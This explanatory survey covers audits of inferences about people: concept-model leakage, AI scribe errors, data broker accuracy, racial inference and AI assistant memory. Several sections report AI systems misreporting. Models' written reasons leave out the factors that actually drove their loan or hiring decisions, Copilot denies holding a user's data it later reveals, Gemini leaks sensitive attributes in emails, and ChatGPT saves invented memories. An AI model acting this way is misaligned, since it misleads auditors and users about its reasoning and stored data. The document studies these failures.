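Here y is the outcome the model predicts, ĉ is its score for a concept, and c is the concept's true value. H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much knowing the score or the true value reduces that uncertainty. Negative results count as zero. Suppose everyone in the lender's second district defaults and nobody in the first does. The concept's true value is the same for all applicants, so knowing it removes none of the uncertainty, while knowing the score removes all of it. Leakage is then 1, the maximum.

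Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that ordinary accuracy checks could not distinguish. The table shows one pair, trained on artificial data. The last column shows how much less accurate each model was than a decision layer trained on the true concepts, even after the researchers had corrected every concept.

| Form of the concept scores | Concepts correct (%) | Decisions correct (%) | Shortfall after correction (points) |
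|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities between 0 and 1 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Unbounded numbers | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30.1 |

An auditor who checked only whether the concepts were accurate would have slightly preferred the second model.

The leakage score is becoming a standard test, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) includes it in a set of measures for comparing concept models. But concepts that leak little, and so score low, may also explain little about a model's decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the score to four designs, training each once. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.0017 because it predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts.

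### Reducing leakage

The simplest remedy is to turn each score into a yes or no before the decision layer receives it, and to train that layer on the true concepts. In the lender's case, 0.60 and 0.62 would both become "yes", removing the difference that encoded the district. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero in models built this way.

This approach works well only if the concepts are sufficient for the decision. When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts and gave a decision layer the true values of the rest, its accuracy fell from 100% to 84% on birds, and by about as much on skin lesions. More flexible concept scores can leak the missing information, which hides the fact that the concepts are insufficient. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer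 has spread, which none of the biopsy's concepts describes, so the model might encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread too.

Newer designs try to keep more accuracy without leaking. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests one by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. This test is much like the control tasks for probes. If the retrained model still predicts well, it must be getting information from somewhere other than the concepts. The new design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. A popular alternative, which needs no human labels for its concepts, leaked strongly.

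*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether developers should eliminate leakage, because some designs lose much of their accuracy if they rely on the concepts alone. That argument is reasonable for a model that identifies birds but weaker for one that decides on loans, because an applicant can't dispute information that the lender's report doesn't show. Most of the evidence comes from photographs, scans and artificial data, so how much a lending model would leak remains unknown.

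### Summaries of care records

A written summary can mislead through what it leaves out. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this on 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers for a London local authority. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each description with the person's gender swapped, and kept only pairs that matched in length, sentence by sentence. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019, then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

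Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health for men than for women, and 8% more related to mental health. It also chose different words for men and women.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
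| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" is on the list because Gemma often began a summary about a woman by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a summary about a man by describing the man himself.

Individual pairs could differ more than the averages show. Given the same notes about an 84-year-old living alone, Gemma wrote that the man had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" and that the woman was independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the text about the man named delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the text about the woman referred to "health complications".

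Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the notes. A reviewer could therefore check a woman's summary against her file, find every sentence supported, and still miss the problem. To see it, the reviewer would have to compare her summary with that of a man whose file was otherwise identical.

Rickman did not measure whether the wording affects anyone's care. It plausibly could, because councils allocate care according to need and staff form impressions from what they read, but a later assessment in person might correct those impressions. Testing this would require giving care managers matched summaries and comparing the support they recommend. The study also excluded longer records and those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, where swapping the gender would not produce a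 comparable case.

### AI-written notes in the patient record

In many clinics, language models now write the original notes too. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor is supposed to correct before it enters the patient's record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at a Californian health system, in which 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes this way and rated 356 of the drafts.

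The doctors found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, and 11.5% contained something that nobody had said. They judged that 5.3% had at least one error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another, which the doctor rated less serious, listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

These errors were in drafts, and Taylor and colleagues did not count how many survived into the record. Of the 960 notes with editing data, 14.9% entered the record unedited. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the rated ones, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would have entered the record unedited and with a serious error, or about 60 over the whole pilot. The true number of notes with surviving serious errors could be lower, because doctors may leave a note unedited when they see that it is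 right, or higher, because they may edit one sentence and miss an error in the next.

*From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training doctors to use AI scribes, finds that published studies do not measure whether clinicians catch the scribes' errors. There is evidence that clinicians miss some. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found these mistakes with the scribes that British health services use. None of the 27 products in use is regulated as a medical device. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff had seen invented content, including drug allergies, living arrangements and smoking status. A later reader could easily take such details as established facts about the patient.

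An error in the note can also come from an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. Two commercial scribes repeated 11 and 12 of them in the note. Of the ten mistakes in translating the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other all ten. A doctor who needs an interpreter would have difficulty catching these mistakes, because the note matches what the doctor heard.

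### Reasons that models leave out

Written reasoning can be an incomplete audit trail, even though it is supposed to explain the decision. In earlier résumé-screening experiments, Karvonen and Marks found explanations that never mentioned the race or gender that changed the outcome. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for such unstated factors and applies it to seven models that decided on job interviews, loans and university admissions.

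A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might matter. For each attribute, the system rewrites applications in two versions, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it, and the model under test decides on both. Arcuschin and colleagues report an attribute as an unstated factor if the decision changes significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

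In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, without citing gender or race as a reason. The search also found factors that few auditors would have thought to test. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 points higher when the text suggested good English and 4.4 points higher when the tone was formal.

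Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other after reasoning that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The search found 34 of the secret ones and correctly set aside all the open ones. It can miss any attribute that the first language model doesn't suggest, and some rewritten applications may differ from the originals in more than the intended attribute. The factors it finds are not necessarily unfair, since a lender might have a legitimate reason to consider some of them.

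xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned attributes much more often than the other models did. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the search counts an attribute as stated even when the model dismisses it, and in loan decisions Grok often called demographic details irrelevant. If such a detail did affect the decision, denying its influence would mislead an auditor more than not mentioning it.

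How often models are found to leave out their reasons also depends on the evaluation method. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined whether models acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. One automated judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another method rated 82.6% as faithful, although both ranked the models in a similar order. Several models acknowledged a hint in their internal reasoning but not in the answer shown to users, so an organisation that stores only the answer loses part of the evidence.

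*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that omits a hint is not necessarily false. The more attempts a model had at the same question, the more often its reasoning mentioned some kinds of hint. The paper concludes that these hints were probably shaping the reasoning even when the text left them out. Extra attempts made little difference for other kinds of hint.

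Even if that is right, it is little help to someone whose file contains one explanation from one attempt. To find out whether religion affected that person's loan, an auditor would have to rerun the application with religion removed, using the same model version and prompt, and repeat this several times because the answers vary. The auditor can't do this if the lender kept the explanation but not the prompt and the model version.

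## Surveys and tests that compare stored profiles with the people they describe

Checking a stored inference can be easier than rerunning a decision, because a researcher needs only a copy of the company's record and a way to ask the person it describes whether it is true.

### How often data brokers are right

A data broker collects information about people, usually without dealing with them directly, and sells it to other companies. Many brokers track browsing with cookies, small files that let a company recognise the same browser on different websites. A broker may, for example, mark a browser as a woman's because it has visited makeup sites. Advertisers buy groups of browsers with the same label, called segments, such as "males 25–35".

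Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 segments from 19 brokers. For most of the work they used Pureprofile, a company that pays its members to answer surveys and asks for their age and gender when they join. Over four weeks in late 2016, they matched members' cookies with cookies that brokers had marked. They then counted, for example, how many of the matched cookies that one broker had marked as male belonged to members who said they were men.

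Accuracy here means the share of a broker's flags that are correct. The researchers could not calculate how many men a broker had missed, because brokers record only that an attribute is present. A cookie without a "male" flag might belong to a woman or to someone the broker knew nothing about.

For each attribute, the table compares the average accuracy across brokers with the share of the population that has the attribute, because picking cookies at random would be right that often.

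| Segment | Brokers tested | Correct (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 14 | 42.3 | 50 |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 11 | 24.4 | 26.5 |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7 | 10 |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7 | 18 |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0 | 18 |
| Interested in sports | 14 | 87.4 | 67 |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1 | 48 |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8 | 56 |

A broker that marked everybody as interested in sports would be right two-thirds of the time, so the much higher figures for interests than for gender and age do not by themselves show that brokers identify interests better. Compared with random selection, the interest segments were 30% to 71% more accurate, and the age segments were 7% to 77% more accurate.

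The chance figures are the weakest part of this comparison because they describe the general population, not Pureprofile's members. For travel, the 56% is the share of Australians who own a passport, but a panel member counted as interested in travel if they had expressed a wish to travel even once. If 75% of members had done so, the brokers' 72.8% would be slightly worse than chance. Similarly, if 58% of the matched members were women, a broker that assigned "male" at random would be right 42% of the time, almost exactly the average that Neumann and colleagues found.

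Individual brokers' accuracy on gender ranged from 25.7% to 62.7%, and only three of the 14 were right more than half the time. Accuracy averaged 37.2% for people in households with children and 51.4%, barely better than chance, for people in households without them. The researchers suggest that family members share devices, so a broker may have correctly detected a man's browsing on a computer whose registered panel member was his wife.

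The result for men aged 25 to 54 makes the brokers look worse than it should. For most brokers, the researchers could check only men aged 25 to 44, but the figure for chance covers all men aged 25 to 54.

Advertisers don't have to rely on a single broker's labels. In a separate test in Australia, six ad-buying platforms each ran a charity campaign aimed at men aged 25 to 54 and could choose their own data and websites. On average, 59% of the ads reached the intended group, more than twice the 26.5% expected by chance. The platforms may have picked better brokers or websites, or the result may differ because another company, Nielsen, checked who saw the ads. For ordinary banner ads, targeting raised the cost by 151% but the share of ads reaching the right people by only 123%. Advertisers can calculate this and stop paying for targeting, but people with wrong labels usually don't know about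 them.

### The right facts about the wrong person

A profile can be wrong because the broker guessed badly, or because it attached correct information to the wrong person. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the 'right' customers?*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these causes. They bought five American segments of people who make IT decisions at their companies. Three brokers had inferred this role from online behaviour. The other two sold lists with details such as names, job titles and email addresses, covering about 24 million people.

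None of the five segments reached the right people more often than ads shown at random on the same websites. The lists did slightly better than the inferred segments, but essential details such as job function or location were wrong for most people on them. The researchers also found signs that companies were linking people on the lists to the wrong cookies. Correcting a job title with the broker would not fix a wrong link, because a different company may do the linking.

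Newer measurements are scarce. In The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers and the industry itself* (2024), Neumann reported that the quality of many brokers' profiles had not improved in eight years. The article also describes people who obtained their own files, including Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at an advertising company. Garcia is married and has no children, but a large broker listed her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two. She had also seen one person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic donor. She blamed the way brokers make money, since they can sell a person's data more often if that person is in more segments.

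Such cases can't show how common errors are, because people with absurd files are more likely to talk to a reporter, but they do show what kinds of claims are sold. Joshua Lowcock, who runs a media company, found a profile that described him as a heavy drinker and smoker, and says he is neither. Jordan Abbott, the chief privacy officer of the broker Acxiom, called its inferences "informed guesses" and hoped that no one would be denied benefits or credit because of wrong ones. According to The Record, insurers regularly buy personal data to help set prices.

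### Whose profile is accurate

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues ran five field tests with 15 brokers to find out who gets an accurate profile. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. The researchers link this to the time people spend online and the number of devices they own, which give brokers more data. They call the lack of information about poorer people a "data desert".

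Differences between brokers, including their methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Klein's summary of a talk by Tucker, *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*, reports that higher prices did not bring greater accuracy either. A company therefore could not expect to get better information about poor applicants by switching brokers or paying more.

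Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, found a similar pattern in birth years, which are much easier to check. They took the names and addresses of 35,720 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers from four racial and ethnic groups and the same mix of ages in each, and paid the broker Experian about $518 to add each voter's birth year. They counted a birth year as correct if it was within one year of the one in the public voter file.

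| Voters | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | No match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64 | 17 | 18 |
| Black | 59 | 20 | 21 |
| Asian | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Hispanic | 51 | 23 | 27 |

The gaps were wider when voters were also grouped by poverty or age. Experian had the correct birth year for 67% of White voters in the least poor postcodes and 45% of Hispanic voters in the poorest. Among Hispanic voters, it was correct for 32% of those under 26 and 65% of those over 54.

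Hispanic voters might have more missing or wrong records only because more of them live in poor areas, so Kaplan and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included age, gender and local poverty as well as ethnicity. For a White man of average age in an area of average poverty, the model predicted a 40% chance of a missing or wrong record. The researchers report that being Hispanic raises this risk by 83%, but their calculation gives an 83% increase in the odds. This raises the chance from 40% to about 55%, which is still a large difference.

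The researchers tested a marketing service that closed in 2021, and could not get access to the services Experian sells for credit, housing or employment decisions. Those may use better data. But Experian also sells identity checks, and a person whose birth year doesn't match the file could fail one. Some people had already been unable to get a Covid vaccine because a broker could not confirm their identity from its records.

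### What Google showed its users

In October 2014, Google's Ad Settings page showed users the age range and gender that Google had inferred for them. For *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018) asked people to copy the page into a survey and state their real age and gender. Of the 501 people who finished, 481 gave usable answers.

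| Inference from activity across the web | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | None shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, logged in | 74 | 8 | 18 |
| Gender, logged out | 21 | 5 | 74 |
| Age, logged in | 65 | 16 | 18 |
| Age, logged out | 11 | 11 | 79 |

When Google displayed a gender for a logged-in user, it was right about 90% of the time (74 out of 82), far more often than the brokers. However, people can tell Google their age and gender when they open an account, so some of these correct results may repeat what users entered. The results for logged-out users are a better test of inference, but Google mostly showed nothing for them. When it did show an age, it was right half the time, though this covers fewer than 20 people.

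The survey shows why an accuracy figure should come with a count of the people the system made no guess about. A system that guesses only when it is confident will look accurate, but it would have to make the difficult guesses too for a buyer who needs a label for everyone. Tschantz and colleagues also could not tell whether Google chose ads using the attributes it displayed. Google later closed the page to logged-out users, so nobody can repeat that part of the survey.

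### Personality scores without a true answer

Personality is a construct, so a job applicant's view of their own conscientiousness isn't enough to show whether a score is right. An auditor can still run a reliability test to see whether the score is stable. If a product gives one applicant two clearly different scores for the same résumé, at least one score is wrong under any definition of the trait.

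*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality from a résumé or social media profile. Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as clients, and Crystal claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its products, but neither separated clients who used its products for hiring from those who used them for other purposes, such as sales. The auditors collected real applicants' profiles, changed one thing at a time, and compared the scores.

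The auditors measured stability in two ways. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, which shows whether applicants stay in the same order. Textbooks on psychological testing treat 0.80 as enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals. The auditors required 0.90. They also tested whether one version produced generally higher scores. Suppose three applicants score 60, 70 and 80 when they submit PDFs, and 50, 60 and 70 when they submit plain text. The correlation is perfect, but an employer who compares one applicant's PDF with another's text file gives the first applicant a 10-point advantage based only on file format.

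| What changed | Crystal stable? | Humantic AI stable? |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | No | Yes |
| LinkedIn address included in the résumé | Not tested | No |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile as the source | No | No |
| Same input, scored again immediately | Yes | Yes |
| Same input, scored again after 31 days | Yes | No |

A "no" means that at least one personality trait failed one of the two tests, so some traits may have been stable. Still, an employer who scored one candidate with Humantic AI in March and another in April could be comparing results from what were in effect two different tests.

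The test of LinkedIn addresses showed that when a résumé contained an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, Humantic AI linked the two and stored that link. It then calculated the personality score from the LinkedIn profile and ignored the résumé, without telling the user. Sometimes it linked the email address to the wrong profile. An applicant in that position could submit a new résumé and still receive a score based on someone else's profile.

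A score must be stable to be valid, but stability is not enough. A product that based extraversion on the number of letters in an applicant's surname would pass every test in the table. Because stability is necessary, Rhea and colleagues could reject the two products as valid personality tests without settling whether personality can be measured from a résumé.

### When the auditor has to guess too

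Auditors who want to know whether a system treats racial groups differently often have no record of anyone's race, so they infer it. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means the results must be scaled so that the probabilities for all races add up to 1. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that an area is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and 3 in 1,000 of its White residents. The two products are 0.5 × 0.001 and 0.5 × 0.003, so someone with that surname in that area has a 25% probability of being Black. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

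Researchers can test estimates of people's race where those people have stated it themselves. *Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the non-profit Upturn, did this with Uber users who had agreed to share their demographic details for research. The estimates overstated some gaps between groups and understated others, according to the summary in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025). They could still help identify which group was worse off.

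Imana and colleagues studied how such errors affect audits of online advertising. The auditor runs two ads at the same time for the same audience, which has equal numbers of Black and White people. For example, one ad might be for a job that a platform might steer toward White users, and the other for one that should be neutral. The auditor measures skew as the difference between the two ads in the share of viewers who are Black. Running the ads together controls for things that affect both, such as who is online.

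To test the accuracy of BISG, researchers applied it to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records race. They labelled people as Black or White when the estimated probability of that race passed 50%. Of those labelled Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to another group, so only about half the labels were right. Of those labelled White, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to another group.

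A calculation shows how these error rates affect an audit. Suppose the neutral ad reaches 10% of everyone, while the job ad reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of White users. Assume for simplicity that the platform treats users from other groups the same way as White users. The auditor targets 10,000 people from each group.

| | Black viewers of the job ad | White viewers of the job ad | Black share (%) | Gap from the neutral ad (points) |
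|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience built from true race | 870 | 1,130 | 43.5 | 6.5 |
| Audience built from inferred race | 1,001 | 1,093 | 47.8 | 2.2 |

In the second row, "Black" and "White" are the auditor's labels. Each group contains a mixture of races, so the platform appears to treat Black and White people more alike than it does. The measured gap is roughly the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two groups' real Black shares, here 50% minus 14%. The skew would easily pass the usual test of statistical significance with true race but fail it with inferred race, and the auditor would report no evidence of bias.

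Imana and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, inference errors always make the auditor underestimate any skew the platform has. If the platform has no skew, the errors don't create a false one, because they affect both ads equally. The researchers also propose a correction that uses known error rates to estimate how many Black and White people saw each ad. In simulations, it detected skews that the uncorrected audit missed. Estimating the error rates still requires data on true race for a comparable population.

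The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's actual race, or to something close to it. If a platform responded to neighbourhood instead, an audience the auditor had partly sorted by neighbourhood could show a larger skew than one sorted by race. Something like this might explain why the errors in the Uber data went in both directions. Companies have the same difficulty when they check themselves. After a settlement with the US government, Meta built a system to reduce bias in ads for housing, jobs and credit. The system uses BISG, and Imana and colleagues could not tell whether it accounts for the method's errors.

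### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

Many AI assistants now have a memory, which usually includes notes that the assistant saves during one conversation and uses in later ones. These notes are in plain language, unlike the user model in a chatbot's activations, so a researcher can compare each one with what the user wrote.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about its users. They studied 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and Europe, who had used European data protection law to obtain copies of their chat histories and then donated them. The researchers found 2,050 saved memories in the histories of 65 of these people. The user's message contained a request to save or forget something in only 84 cases (4%), and ChatGPT had initiated the other 96% itself. The researchers identified requests by searching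 for words such as "remember" and "store". The examples they give are all English, and more than half the participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed some requests in other languages.

OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the memories under the definitions in European law. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, most often about health. About a third of participants had health information in their stored memories. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

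GPT-4o also identified psychological information in 52% of the memories, and here the annotators agreed with it much more often (93%). One memory recorded that a user feared failure, particularly about major career decisions. But the category is broad. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological memories contained a desire, and the researchers count preferences and goals as desires, so a memory about someone's taste in music could qualify.

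### Whether the memories are true

The study's best-known accuracy figure is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. The researchers counted how many of the words in a memory also appear in the user's history, and the result depends heavily on how much of that history they include.

| Text compared with the memory | Average overlap (%) |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47 |
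| All the user's messages in that conversation | 63 |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70 |
| The same, plus memories from all past conversations | 84 |

The last two rows include notes that ChatGPT itself wrote. If it saved a mistaken note and later saved a similar one, the second would seem well grounded because it repeated the first. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones.

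Word overlap can also miss an unsupported conclusion. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Most of the words match, and the conclusion is plausible, but someone choosing music for a friend's party might make the same request.

A second test handles such cases better. GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each memory. It judged that 77% of the memories stated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. In a sample of 50, human annotators agreed with almost all of its ratings. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not access. ChatGPT invented others. When asked to give someone a more interesting occupation, it made up creative director for a sustainable fashion brand and saved that as a memory.

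If about 9% of the memories had weak or no support, the 65 people had roughly 185 such memories, or nearly three each. The number of false memories could be higher or lower, because Dash and colleagues compared the memories with conversations and did not ask the participants whether the memories were true. For example, when a person asks about a parent's illness, the system may store a memory that fits the conversation but wrongly attributes the illness to that person.

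### Memories that users cannot see

The donated histories contain only the memories that ChatGPT recorded as separate notes. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) investigated whether assistants retain more than they display. They tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026.

The researchers invented two people with 83 attributes each, including health conditions, finances, family events and identity numbers. They chose unusual values so that the assistant would be unlikely to guess one correctly. A program then held ordinary conversations with the assistant as these people, mentioning the attributes while asking for help with everyday tasks, but never asking it to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history, kept the saved memory, and looked for the attributes by opening the memory page, asking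 the assistant generally what it remembered, and asking about each attribute by name.

| Attributes found (%) | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page did. The assistants differed widely. Claude had no gap, and Gemini and Copilot displayed nothing. A ChatGPT user who read the whole memory page would have seen little more than half of what the assistant could still repeat.

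Even specific questions did not reveal all the stored information. When asked directly, Copilot denied having one invented person's date of birth, but it supplied the date in response to a more manipulative prompt. An assistant's statement that it has no record of something is therefore poor evidence that no record exists. Similarly, chatbots that decline to guess a user's race may still act on a guess.

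The assistants might have drawn the missing attributes from chat history that the researchers had deleted but the company had not yet removed, rather than from a hidden memory store. A further experiment makes this plausible. Jarin and colleagues deleted both the history and the saved memory, waited 48 hours, and repeated the specific questions. ChatGPT still gave the correct value in 26.7% of its answers, compared with 35.0% when only the history had been deleted. Copilot's rate hardly changed, from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Gemini's fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%.

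Deletion worked much better for Copilot in a second set of accounts, where only 1.9% of the answers were still correct afterwards. The experiment used only two invented people, so it is hard to say what made the difference. They had stated every attribute outright, so the experiment measures how well assistants retain facts, not how many inferences they keep. A mistaken inference would be harder to find by questioning the assistant, because the user would have to think to ask about something they had never said.

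In the second set of accounts, the user pasted in text, such as an email, that happened to contain phrases like "remember this". Counting attributes found by any of the three methods, the share that Copilot retained rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. The researchers then had Gemini write and send emails from an account with these memories. At least once, it included 59 of the 83 attributes in a message to an outside recipient, among them a miscarriage and a family estrangement, though nobody had mentioned them in that conversation.

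## Studies and inquiries with access to scores in use

Jarin and colleagues could not open the company's records, so they had to question each assistant to find out what it had stored. A few researchers and official investigators have been able to examine the inner workings of a system in use, and some have seen the scores it gave to real people, the data behind those scores, and what later happened to those people.

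### A health score that matched its own target

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to rank patients for the limited places. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and had each patient's score, medical records and costs. The software did not use race as an input.

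The score predicted the cost of a patient's care well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. An auditor who compared the score only with actual costs would have found little wrong with it.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the score with patients' health. Patients with scores in the top 3% were selected automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness.

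The gap exists because Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick White patients. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient each have five chronic illnesses. The White patient sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year. The Black patient can't see them as often and costs $8,000, the same as a White patient with four illnesses. A perfect forecast of costs would rank those two patients equally, even though the Black patient is sicker. Cost was a proxy label for need, and it understated the needs of Black patients relative to those of White patients.

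To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This covers only automatic selection. Doctors also had a say in who enrolled, so it doesn't give the exact change in enrolment.

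The researchers then worked with the software's developer on data from about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the team changed the target from cost alone to a combination of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Race was not an input to the software, so removing it could not have produced this reduction.

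The hospital had health records for patients regardless of their score, so the researchers largely avoided the problem of selective labels. But they measured illness by counting diagnosed illnesses, and people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate how much sicker the Black patients were.

### Nationality in a Dutch risk model

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that helps pay for childcare. The tax office's benefits directorate used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. An inaccurate application is not necessarily fraudulent, since a parent can make an honest mistake about hours or income. The report also describes self-learning algorithms as ones that change how they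 work without a person programming each change.

Amnesty's researchers found that the model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already investigated this use of nationality. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, it concluded that the practice was unlawful because the directorate could have managed with less intrusive information, and discriminatory because treating applicants differently by nationality was out of proportion to the purpose.

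The authority's first attempt to establish the facts shows why access matters. In 2017 it asked the tax office whether the office held data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and whether it used nationality to pick people for extra checks. The tax office answered no to both. In April 2019 the director of the benefits directorate conceded that the first answer was incorrect and the second incomplete. That month the authority visited the directorate, demanded documents, interviewed staff and looked at the computer systems itself.

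According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most were from low-income families, and ethnic minorities were overrepresented. The affair brought down the Dutch government. But a high score from the model was only one way a family could come under suspicion, and the tax office also recorded suspicions in another system.

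### A register of suspicions

From November 2013 to February 2020, the tax office used a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud signalling facility. For its next investigation, *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) obtained a copy of the whole database and found 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people, some of them children. Taxes accounted for 87% of the entries and benefits for only 10%, so most people in the register were not there because of the childcare affair.

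Entries came from anonymous tips, the police, local councils and the tax office's own selection rules, which picked out tax returns and benefit applications for checking. A request from another public body for information about someone could also become an entry. The authority estimates that about 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud.

For a time, staff who uploaded batches of selected tax returns ticked a box marked "fraud" for every person by default. One employee explained that about 80% of the returns the team handled needed a correction because people could not prove the expenses they had claimed, but acknowledged that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraudulent. By that estimate, about one in five of the people the team labelled had filed returns that needed no correction.

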